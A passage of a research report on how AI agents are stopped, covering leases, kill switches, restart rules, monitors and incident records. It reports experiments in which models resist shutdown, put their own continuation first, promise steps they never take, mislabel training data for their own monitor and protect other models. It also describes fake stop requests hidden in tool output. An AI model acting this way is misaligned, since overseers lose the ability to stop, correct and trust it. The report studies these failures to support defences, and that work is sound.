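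If nobody reviews a delayed payment and the bank releases the money automatically when the delay ends, the hold is a fail-open design that only postpones the payment. Recoverable deletion protects a file only if the agent cannot empty the bin. Perez also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

### Who can give a stop command

A criminal who can send stop commands can shut down a company's payments or defences. The system therefore has to check who sent each command and whether that person may order that particular stop. Perez argues that this check, like the stop itself, must run outside the agent.

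Authentication can also prevent the person best placed to help from stopping an agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent overheats an oven and the only person at home is a child without an account. Perez proposes that equipment an agent controls have a clearly marked manual switch that anyone present can use. Such a switch would also work when the service that checks passwords is offline.

People still have to know that they may use the switch. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at Davis station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. These incidents show that a working button is not enough, but two cases can't establish that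 the campaign caused the faster response.

An open stop is best where the danger is easy to see, stopping is safe and misuse would do little harm. For example, any employee might be allowed to pause the invoice agent's payments for 15 minutes, while only named staff could revoke keys, delete the queue or restart the agent. The company would need to limit repeated pauses, or someone could keep payments on hold all day.

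### Heartbeats and leases

A stop command is useless if it can't reach the agent. A dead man's switch solves this by acting when a signal stops, the way a train brakes when its driver releases a pedal.

Many systems already send regular signals called heartbeats. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, a server marks an agent as unreachable if it receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 times the agent's normal interval. This allows for one lost message and some delay. The agent may still be making payments after the server marks it as unreachable.

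A lease also makes the agent stop, because its permission to act expires unless an overseer renews it. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute and loses contact just after renewing a 30-second lease can take up to 10 more actions. With a five-minute lease, it could take up to 100.

Short leases lapse needlessly if renewal messages get lost. If each of the three renewal attempts independently fails 1% of the time, all three will fail for about one lease in a million (0.01³). The agent gets a new lease about every ten seconds, or roughly three million times a year, so it would stop needlessly about three times a year.

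Outages make this estimate too optimistic. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause that blocks all three attempts, the chance of a needless lapse rises to about one in 1,000 per lease. If the renewal service is down for more than 30 seconds, every agent that depends on it stops. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers that reduces this risk by using several coordinators. An agent whose lease is about to expire contacts every coordinator it can reach, so a single faulty one cannot make the lease lapse.

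An agent whose clock is behind may also keep working after the lease has ended by its overseer's clock. The supercomputer design counts the lease from the moment the agent sends its request, not from when the reply arrives, and subtracts a safety margin. It uses the agent's monotonic clock, which cannot jump backwards when someone corrects the time. An agent with a 30-second lease and a two-second margin would stop 28 seconds after sending its last successful request.

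An expired lease does not prove that the agent has stopped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a worker that freezes when its computer runs short of memory and resumes after its lease has expired, without detecting that another worker has taken over. The remedy is to include in each request a number that increases every time the system reassigns the work. The service that receives the request refuses it if the number is out of date. A bank is unlikely to check a customer's internal numbers, so the company would have to route payments through a service of its own that checks them.

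The agent must not be able to renew its own lease, and who can renew it determines which failures it detects. If a server renews the lease automatically, the lease will lapse when the server fails but not when every employee has gone home. The invoice agent could be required to hold two leases, a 30-second one renewed by the monitor and a four-hour one renewed by an employee on duty. The longer lease would show that an employee had recently been available, but not that they had looked at any payments.

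The designer must also decide what happens when a lease lapses. An agent that makes payments can usually hold them safely, but one that controls a chemical process would need to start an orderly shutdown or hand control to a simpler system. That fallback needs regular tests, since even a purpose-built automatic shutdown can fail, as the one on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig did in 2010.

### Processors that need renewed permission

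In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building a dead man's switch into AI processors. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each controlling a simple but essential function. A circuit generates a random number, and an outside authority returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, every operation uses one unit, and the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero. Petrie argues that the switch has to work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

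An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the functions they control. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar licence whose expiry could slow a chip down instead of shutting it off.

These proposals are meant for stolen or diverted chips and would be a poor way to stop one payment. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so chips can keep working through a network outage. At 20 actions a minute, an agent could take 28,800 actions in a day. Switching off the chip would also stop everyone else's work on it. Counting operations is still useful for ordinary leases. An invoice agent's lease could expire after 30 seconds or three payments, whichever came first, and the payment limit would hold even if the clock was wrong.

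The licensing authority would also become a point of failure. An attacker who destroyed every copy of its signing keys would stop the chips permanently, and one who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends backing up the keys and requiring several parties to act together to use them, but does not say who those parties should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that cloud providers can already deny customers access to processors, but that off-switches inside chips remain largely theoretical.

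### Keeping the agent no faster than its overseers

A stop that works perfectly can still come too late. Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for harmful interactions between controllers and the things they control, even when no component has failed. One hazard they identify is an agent that acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Intervention may be delayed because a warning sits in a queue, or because the company requires several people to agree before anyone can use the kill command.

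They conclude that oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that affects safety. If it isn't, the system must slow the agent down or hold its outputs until the overseers catch up. Their model company takes about 30 minutes to get a suspicious session to a human reviewer, a figure from OpenAI's account of its own monitoring. At 20 actions a minute, an agent could take 600 actions in that time. To limit the agent to 10 actions, the company would have to slow it to one every three minutes.

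Holding outputs avoids that slowdown only if reviewers can keep up. If the agent produces 20 actions a minute and reviewers can check five, the backlog grows by 900 an hour. The requirement is therefore practical mainly when it covers a small class of consequential actions or when an automatic check can clear most actions.

The analysis can't show how often any of this happens. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a hypothetical company and deliberately did not rank the hazards. Their list may also have gaps, because it is based on roughly 250 detailed failure scenarios that a language model generated and the team then checked. But the argument about speed follows from comparing two delays, so it doesn't depend on the scenarios.

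### Restarting after a stop

Even after an outage ends, it may be unsafe for an agent to carry on where it left off, because it may have missed a policy change or a cancellation while out of contact. Under ASP, a server marks an unreachable agent as active again as soon as the agent sends any message. This is sensible for a status display but would be a bad rule for restoring the agent's permission to make payments.

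*HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, has a stricter procedure. A restarted agent first fetches the current state of the home from a shared record. If it sends a command based on an older state or uses an expired lease, the main agent rejects the command, and the restarted agent must update itself and request new permission. The main agent also sorts interrupted tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. It reissues a task in progress only if a working agent can do it and current policy allows a new lease.

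Another check is to invalidate an agent's credentials when it restarts. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Nvidia's OpenShell, software for running agents in closed environments, does this and issues new ones. A leftover copy of the agent could not then use its old key.

After a harmful incident, Carlucci and colleagues would also require the company to audit everything the agent did while oversight was inadequate, repair the damage and fix the cause before restarting it. Somebody must have the authority to decide that this work is complete, and Perez found no AI law or policy that specifies who that is or what evidence they need. For the invoice agent, that person should decide on each unfinished payment separately. The company could let the agent resume routine payments to established accounts while the $40,000 stays on hold until the bank confirms what happened to the order.

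## Experiments on agents told to stop and on those who must stop them

Many stops are only requests. When an operator types "stop" into the conversation, or a server returns a notice that automated access must end, the model's next output determines whether the work continues. Researchers have measured how often models comply, and how well monitors, evaluators and people recognise actions that should be stopped.

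### A shutdown warning during a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model was told that its next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

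These models had no instruction to accept shutdown. When the user's message included one, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% once the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for a company, because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent rule about stopping. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) puts the highest resistance rate in the study at 97%, despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

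Thorstad cautions that this is a single study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance remaining after clear instructions came from Grok 4.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no malicious instructions. In scenarios built around a motive to resist shutdown, agents took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data, 15.8% of the time. The average across all motives was 20.9%, and the highest rate was 26.0%, for the motive to save effort. The 15.8% is not comparable with the much higher 97% because it counts risky actions, not refusals to obey a stop order.

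Chen and colleagues also found that a model's stated opinions poorly predict its actions. GPT-4.1 endorsed the risky action in 3.25% of cases when asked whether the action was ethical, but took it in 20% of cases when acting as an agent.

### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the maths test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed the resistance to a conflict between the instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. It counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, which was a stricter standard than the original test used.

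| What the model was told | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It must comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the maths task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in about 500 runs each. The threat of replacement did not lower compliance, as it should have if the models had a strong drive to survive. Google DeepMind therefore treats the original result as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that nobody intended. It accepts that resistance could return in a different environment or a larger sample. A model that complies in all 1,000 runs could still have a true failure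 rate of up to about 0.3%.

A commenter on the post replied that the finding misses the point, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, which is also the starting point of the shutdown theorems. On this view, an agent that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is following that reasoning, and an explicit instruction prevents resistance only in the case it covers. A defender of the analysis answered that a model trying to finish its current task is enough to explain the results, which give no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

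A company trying to stop a payment would need different precautions depending on which explanation is right. If conflicting instructions are the cause, one clear sentence saying which instruction takes priority should solve most of the problem. If agents generally avoid shutdown as a by-product of pursuing tasks, the company would need to anticipate every situation in which its agent might do so.

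Later experiments support both explanations. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who a decision would harm. In one pair, agents acted against the intended outcome in 24% of runs when that outcome would lead to their own replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. Other results did not depend on the agent's own survival. Agents resisted their own removal in 10% of runs when nothing else was at stake, and in 54% when their removal would also destroy a free clinic's only copy of its notes. When a budget cut threatened an ordinary tool instead of the agent, they resisted at least as often.

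### Results for models from late 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person asks the agent to deal with a problem, the agent discovers that the right step would shut it down, replace it or restrict it, and the person leaves the decision to the agent. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all runs, the right step never happened. Rates of self-preservation ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same developer also differed widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61% and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest.

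The broad definition of self-preservation includes protesting before complying and returning the decision to the person. Returning the decision accounted for 43% of the cases counted as self-preservation for Claude Haiku 5.5. An invoice agent that hands a doubtful decision back to a person is doing what an escalation path requires. Excluding the cases where Haiku returned the decision would reduce its rate from 61% to about 35%.

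Two changes to the scenarios reduced how often self-preservation blocked the right step. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which this happened fell from 24% to 12%. This suggests that a company can make agents more likely to accept a stop by pausing them and keeping their data. When the step happened automatically unless the agent interfered, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often (35% against 30%), but it blocked the step in fewer than half of those cases, compared with 82% when the agent had to carry out the step itself. An expiring lease also stops an agent without requiring it to act.

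Telling the agent that someone would review its conduct did not significantly change how often it blocked the step. What the agent said matched what it did in only 43% of self-preservation cases, and in 35% it promised to take the step but never did. Monitoring only the conversation would miss many of these failures, and monitoring only the tool calls would miss reports that leave out important facts.

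In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models obey direct requests to stop. They inserted requests into recordings of coding work and asked seven models to continue from there. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or have the program check the request's digital signature to see whether an authorised operator sent it. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to stop in 0.8% of those on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% of those on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those using sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests in every setting.

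These rates are far below those in the maths test, but the tests measure different things. Biyani and colleagues recorded the model's immediate response and did not run its commands, so the model could not interfere with the shutdown. A "stop" response also doesn't prove that a real program would have ended.

In the developer sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the program had confirmed the request's signature, so they did not stem from doubts about who sent it. Other models misread the purpose of the request. When a stop order mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi K3 tried to apply its fix more quickly. In some responses counted as failures, however, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

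### Stop requests that an agent cannot verify

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests with no signature check, which resembles an outage of the service that verifies operators. In another test, they hid a fake stop request in files and query results that the agent read. The correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, with signature check | Genuine requests not obeyed, without check | Fake requests obeyed, without check |
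|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without the check, the average rate of missed stops rose from under 4% to about 17%. Fable 5 is the clearest example of the check's value, since it missed no stops with the check and nearly a quarter without it. Models that obeyed genuine requests tended to obey fake ones too, so much of the difference between models reflects how readily they trust unverified text. A criminal could halt a company's payments by sending a fake request to a trusting model, while a suspicious model might ignore the company's own operator during an outage. The fake requests were few and used only one wording, so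 the differences between models are approximate.

How a stop request reaches an agent also affects its response. Munirathinam asked agents to halt partway through a routine server inspection. When the request appeared in a command's output, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never acknowledged it in 20 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. When the request arrived as a message, the two GPT models acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still completed the inspection every time. These are older models, and ignoring an instruction in a command's output is sometimes right, as the fake requests show.

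Munirathinam later tested six models to compare asking agents to stop with forcing them to. When asked, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent program itself checked for the stop signal and ended the run, it succeeded in all 120 runs, with no false stops in 60 runs that contained no signal. It succeeded every time by design, because the program never gives the model another turn after the signal. This method would not help if the program crashed or the signal failed to arrive.

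### How early a monitor can raise an alarm

An enforced stop still needs something to trigger it. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor for sequences of actions that look harmless individually, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary to an outsider. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It uses these to assign one of five risk levels, the last of which is a violation.

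The researchers used recorded runs to estimate the probability that an agent moves from one level to another in a single step. Multiplying these probabilities repeatedly gives the chance of a violation within a chosen number of steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when that chance is too high. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was below 5% at every level.

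On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

The comparison favors the monitor because mostly the same rules it uses to assess risk also determined which runs counted as violations. The type of task also strongly predicted violations, which occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the 157 others. Flagging every communication and data-handling run at the start would have caught 97% of violations in the full set and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. That is about as good as the monitor's test result, so the experiment gives little evidence that tracking the agent's steps improved detection.

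For an agent that takes 20 actions a minute, a warning of 3.7 steps lasts about 11 seconds, which is enough time for an automatic hold but not for a person to investigate. If one run in 100 led to a violation, the monitor would also produce about 12 false alarms for every real one.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) illustrates the choice between automatic action and a human alert. Its monitor detects repetitive patterns in coding agents' steps that tend to precede failure. At a strict setting it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, which would suit an automatic reset. At a looser setting it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. Most runs in that dataset failed, so the second result is less impressive than it sounds. In the monitor's main test on the same data, a flagged run was only about 2% more likely to fail than an average one.

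A monitor also misses violations in any activity it doesn't cover. If it catches 95% of the violations in the runs it covers, but covers only 80% of runs, it catches 76% overall. In October 2026, an outside review found gaps in one AI laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

### Three kinds of evaluator, three different verdicts

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether different ways of checking an agent's work reach the same verdict. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled simulated customers for an airline and a retailer in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents must follow a written policy. Im ran 90 tasks with each model, three times under each of four arrangements of safety gates, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Three kinds of evaluator then scored every episode:

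- final-state scoring compares the database with the correct result, which the benchmark's designers specified in advance;
- a language-model judge reads the conversation and the tool calls, and decides whether the agent handled the request properly;
- a write check uses no model and asks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Almost all the disagreements were episodes that the judge passed and final-state scoring failed. There were 929 of these, out of 1,007 episodes that failed final-state scoring. In a typical case, an airline agent cancelled a booking against the policy and then ended the conversation politely.

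Two people labelled 120 episodes, without seeing any evaluator's result, to find out which verdicts were right. They found 11 episodes in which the agent made a change the policy forbade and 55 in which it did everything correctly. Im also ran stronger judges on this sample and gave some of them the policy document.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly |
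|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |
| Write check | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 judge with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |

The policy document barely affected the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol catch every forbidden change and reject most of the correct episodes. That might still be acceptable for large payments. With these error rates and the costs in the invoice example, the stricter version of the judge is the better choice whenever more than about one payment in 200 is harmful. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 11 forbidden changes.

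The write check did well because, unlike the judges, it had information on whether the task called for a change. But it does not examine what the change contains. People found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision to change or not change the database was wrong, and the write check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but got the content or timing wrong. A write check would likewise pass the $40,000 payment even if the money went to a criminal's account, because an invoice was due and the agent paid it.

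Final-state scoring would catch that error, but only if the correct account were known in advance. If the company knew the account while the payment was pending, it could put it in the gate. None of the three evaluators was useful for judging whether the agent had followed the policy overall, because always answering "compliant" would have matched people's labels 68.8% of the time, at least as often as any of them did.

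In the experiment, no gate setting produced a statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes, which agents made in 11.1% of episodes without gates. This is partly because, in two of the three gate settings, the program eventually carried out the agent's request whatever the verifier concluded. The third setting could block requests, but it sometimes blocked valid ones. To save space, the program passed the verifier only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the status of a customer's order began at character 950, so the verifier repeatedly refused a legitimate change for lack of evidence. In another, the program had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

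This was an accidental test of degraded oversight. The verifier ran and answered promptly, but part of its evidence was missing, and neither it nor the agent program detected the loss. An invoice gate could fail the same way if a long email thread pushed the supplier's verified account number out of the text the gate reads. In a safer design, the program would report that it had cut the evidence, so that the gate could return "cannot decide".

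### How far human reviewers agree

The two people who labelled Im's episodes often disagreed, although they had the policy and the full conversation in front of them. At first, they agreed in 84% of episodes on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, in 75% on whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone, and in 65% on whether it had followed the policy. They then met to agree on a clearer definition of compliance and relabelled the episodes for it, which raised agreement on that question to 74%. They still had at least one disagreement to resolve in 62 of the 120 episodes.

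Im was one of the two reviewers, and the other worked at the same organisation, so reviewers with less in common might agree less. If approvers at the invoice company differ this much, the person on duty could determine whether a borderline payment goes ahead. It would help to ask approvers a narrower question, such as "Did someone confirm this account by calling the number on file?", which leaves less room for interpretation than "Does this payment comply with policy?"

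The default may also influence approvers. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often judged harm from inaction to be less bad than the same harm from action. If this applies to overseers, an employee might feel less responsible for a fraud that went through on a timeout than for one they approved. That would be another reason to treat silence as refusal.

The human overseers in this section's experiments were simulated, absent or working through recorded episodes, so the results do not measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, or the loss of attention during long periods of monitoring. An approval rate from ordinary use would not measure these either. If employees approve 95% of requests, 95% of the requests may be sound, or nobody may be reading them. To tell the difference, a company could insert known bad requests,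 block their effects and count how many its employees approve.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

Two overseers can agree and both be wrong, though their agreement is often taken as a sign that they are right. Im's judge agreed with itself almost perfectly but passed most of the failures. Different models can also share a weakness. GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes and GPT-4.1 passed 9, so at least 8 got past both. A company that let either judge block a change would have stopped at most three.

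These counts do not establish that the judges' errors are statistically correlated, because two judges that miss 10 and 9 of 11 cases would share about eight misses even if they erred independently. The more serious problem is that both judges missed nearly all the cases of one type. A company that tested them on a mixture of cases might see a moderate average error rate and overlook this.

This undermines the voting calculations, which assumed independent errors. Suppose, for example, that one harmful payment in ten is of a deceptive kind that every monitor misses 90% of the time, and that each monitor misses 1% of the rest. Each monitor then misses about 10% of harmful payments overall. The table compares the share that all the monitors miss with the share expected if their errors were independent.

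| Number of monitors | Expected if errors were independent | With a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 8% |
| Three | 0.1% | 7% |

This happens if the same cases are hard for all the monitors, even if the monitors don't influence one another. In beta-factor terms, most of their misses are shared.

Adding an overseer that uses different evidence should help more than adding another model that reads the same text. In Im's sample, the write check caught all 11 forbidden changes, including those the judges passed. A phone call to the supplier would be a similar check on the invoice payment.

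Overseers might also fail together because one model favours another. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, which the researchers call peer preservation. This behaviour was more common when a model had information that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing patterns in human writing about protecting others or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

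Zhang and colleagues found a related effect when agents prepared training data for a new monitor. The agents mislabelled deceptive examples more often when the monitor would watch the agents themselves than when it would watch another agent or a human employee (21% versus 7%). This is a reason not to let an agent help build its own overseer. Neither study measured whether a model acting as a payment monitor would approve a fraudulent payment to protect the agent that requested it.

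### Which experiments tested degraded oversight

Most of these experiments tested oversight that was working as intended.

| Experiment | State of the oversight |
|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues; Google DeepMind | Working: the shutdown message always arrived |
| Biyani and colleagues | Working in the main tests, with no way to verify requests in the others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Degraded throughout: the simulated person fell silent after handing over the decision |
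| Munirathinam | Working, with the stop enforced by the agent program in some runs and only requested in others |
| Chen and colleagues | Not tested: the agents acted on their own |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori; *Automata from Agent Traces* | Working: the monitor saw every recorded step |
| Im | Gates on in some runs and off in others, and the verifier sometimes lost evidence by accident |

Biyani and colleagues, Munirathinam, and Im each ran the same tasks with and without part of the oversight, but they always removed that part before the tasks began. A test closer to a real outage would take a monitor offline while an agent was working, leave the approver unreachable, and record the harmful actions that went ahead and the legitimate ones that the system held. Zhang and colleagues could also repeat their scenarios with a person who keeps answering, which would show how much of the 26.4% depends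 on the person not answering.

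## What incident records and recent AI agent failures show

Records of real incidents show how people and deployed systems behaved when something went wrong, but they can't isolate causes the way an experiment that deliberately removes an overseer can. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, to study what stops harmful AI systems. The database collects reports of harms and near harms that would not have happened without an AI system.

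### How often anything stopped the system

Nothing stopped the AI system in 972 (80%) of the 1,213 incidents Perez analyzed. Perez started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026, set aside 80 to develop the rules for classifying incidents, and excluded 187 of the other 1,400 because AI was incidental to the harm.

The study does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study does not count this as a stop. It does count Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of Tay's first racist messages.

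| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism inside the system acted in real time | 32 |

Only the last group, which makes up 13% of the 241 stops and less than 3% of all the incidents, resembles a gate or an automatic shutdown. Most of the other stops ended the use of a whole product or service, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone could have stopped a particular action. For example, a court can forbid a company to use a payment agent, but it is unlikely to do so in time to prevent the agent from paying a fraudulent invoice due that afternoon.

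### How two language models coded the incidents

Perez had two language-model systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify every incident using the database's summary and up to eight reports. They agreed on whether to keep an incident in 91% of cases, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Because "no stop" was by far the most common answer, two coders would have agreed on what stopped the system about 63% of the time by chance.

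Perez settled some of the disagreements between the two models personally and others with six rules fixed in advance. Any that remained were resolved against the study's argument, so a disputed stop counted as a stop. Counting disputed stops as no stop would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 82.6%. The finding is therefore fairly stable for the incidents in the database, whatever the models' weaknesses as coders.

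The models could agree and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder cases, and changed the coding of five. Im's language-model judges also shared mistakes with one another.

### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez also assesses whether a stop would have been possible in each incident, and finds none where it was impossible. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something it required was missing. Perez classes 506 of these as legal gaps, where the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and 126 as technical gaps, where the technology did not yet exist.

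One coding rule contributes heavily to that result by automatically classing harm from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez's reason is that these cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. But the coding instructions also state that reliably screening such content before publication is not technically feasible, so a reader could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

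Perez tests the rule by reclassifying as technical the 78 cases in which it settled a disagreement between the models. This lowers the legal share from 80% to 68%. The test is too narrow because the models also applied the rule while coding, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical, only 257 of the 632 gaps (41%) would be legal, and the overall conclusion would reverse.

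The dispute over deepfakes matters little for agents, where the result is very different. The table groups the incidents by how independently the system acted. The figures for stops and unused stops are calculated from Perez's percentages and totals.

| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output for people to use (883 incidents) | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
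| Assists a human decision (210) | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic (120) | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

For agentic systems, technical gaps outnumber legal ones by six to one, but Perez counts as "agentic" any system that pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Vehicles account for 15 of the 30 technical gaps, robots for eight and software agents for six. Six incidents are too few to establish what usually prevents people from stopping a software agent, such as one that pays invoices.

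The table also shows 47 agentic incidents in which nobody used an available stop, more than the legal and technical gaps combined. That would make failures to notice or act on a problem at least as important for agents as missing controls. But the number is uncertain, because most of the coders' disagreements were about whether a stop was unused or missing.

People or mechanisms stopped 32% of agentic systems, compared with 18% of the least autonomous ones, and the difference remained after Perez controlled for the type of harm. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are more cautious about autonomous systems or because those systems pose greater risks. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped: a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept inserting a political topic into its answers after its operators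 first tried to correct it. This is consistent with the much higher rates of resistance in experiments, because half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few AI agents had the means to interfere with their own shutdown.

### A pilot that sorted 177 incidents into tiers of oversight

If people often fail to use an available stop, a company might decide in advance which actions need a person's involvement. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes four tiers based on how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to reverse. The examples below come from the paper's suggestions for finance. The last column shows how a pilot study sorted 177 incidents from the same database into the tiers.

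| Tier | Oversight | Example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system only logs the action | Reading an account balance | 121 |
| 2 | The system notifies a person, who can revoke the action | Paying a scheduled bill | 9 |
| 3 | A person approves the action first | Making a transfer above a set amount | 6 |
| 4 | The system forbids the action, or several people must authorise it | Signing a contract | 41 |

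The $40,000 invoice would belong in tier 3, or in tier 4 if the company set a low limit for irreversible transfers.

The pilot placed 41 incidents (23%) in tier 4, the tier for actions that an agent should never take alone. It assigned an incident to that tier whenever the harm was severe, whatever the action had been, so the 23% doesn't measure how often agents took such actions. The 41 incidents are the ones that other researchers had already labelled as causing tangible harm. A real gate has to assign a tier before anyone knows the outcome. Under the pilot's method, a routine email that happened to cause serious harm would land in tier 4, while a reckless transfer that the bank rejected could land in tier 1.

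Bahidika also estimates how many of the 41 severe events the tiers would have prevented. The system had medium or high autonomy in 26 of them, and Bahidika argues that a ban or a requirement for joint authorisation would probably have helped in those cases. Bahidika says the other 15 would have received tier 2 treatment, but the paper's scoring method puts them in tier 4.

The paper defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action. By that definition, those 15 events, 37% of the severe events, already had an approver in place, so requiring approval would have added nothing. Bahidika acknowledges that the estimate for the other 26 assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out the drawbacks of needless stops.

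### Stop controls in deployed agents

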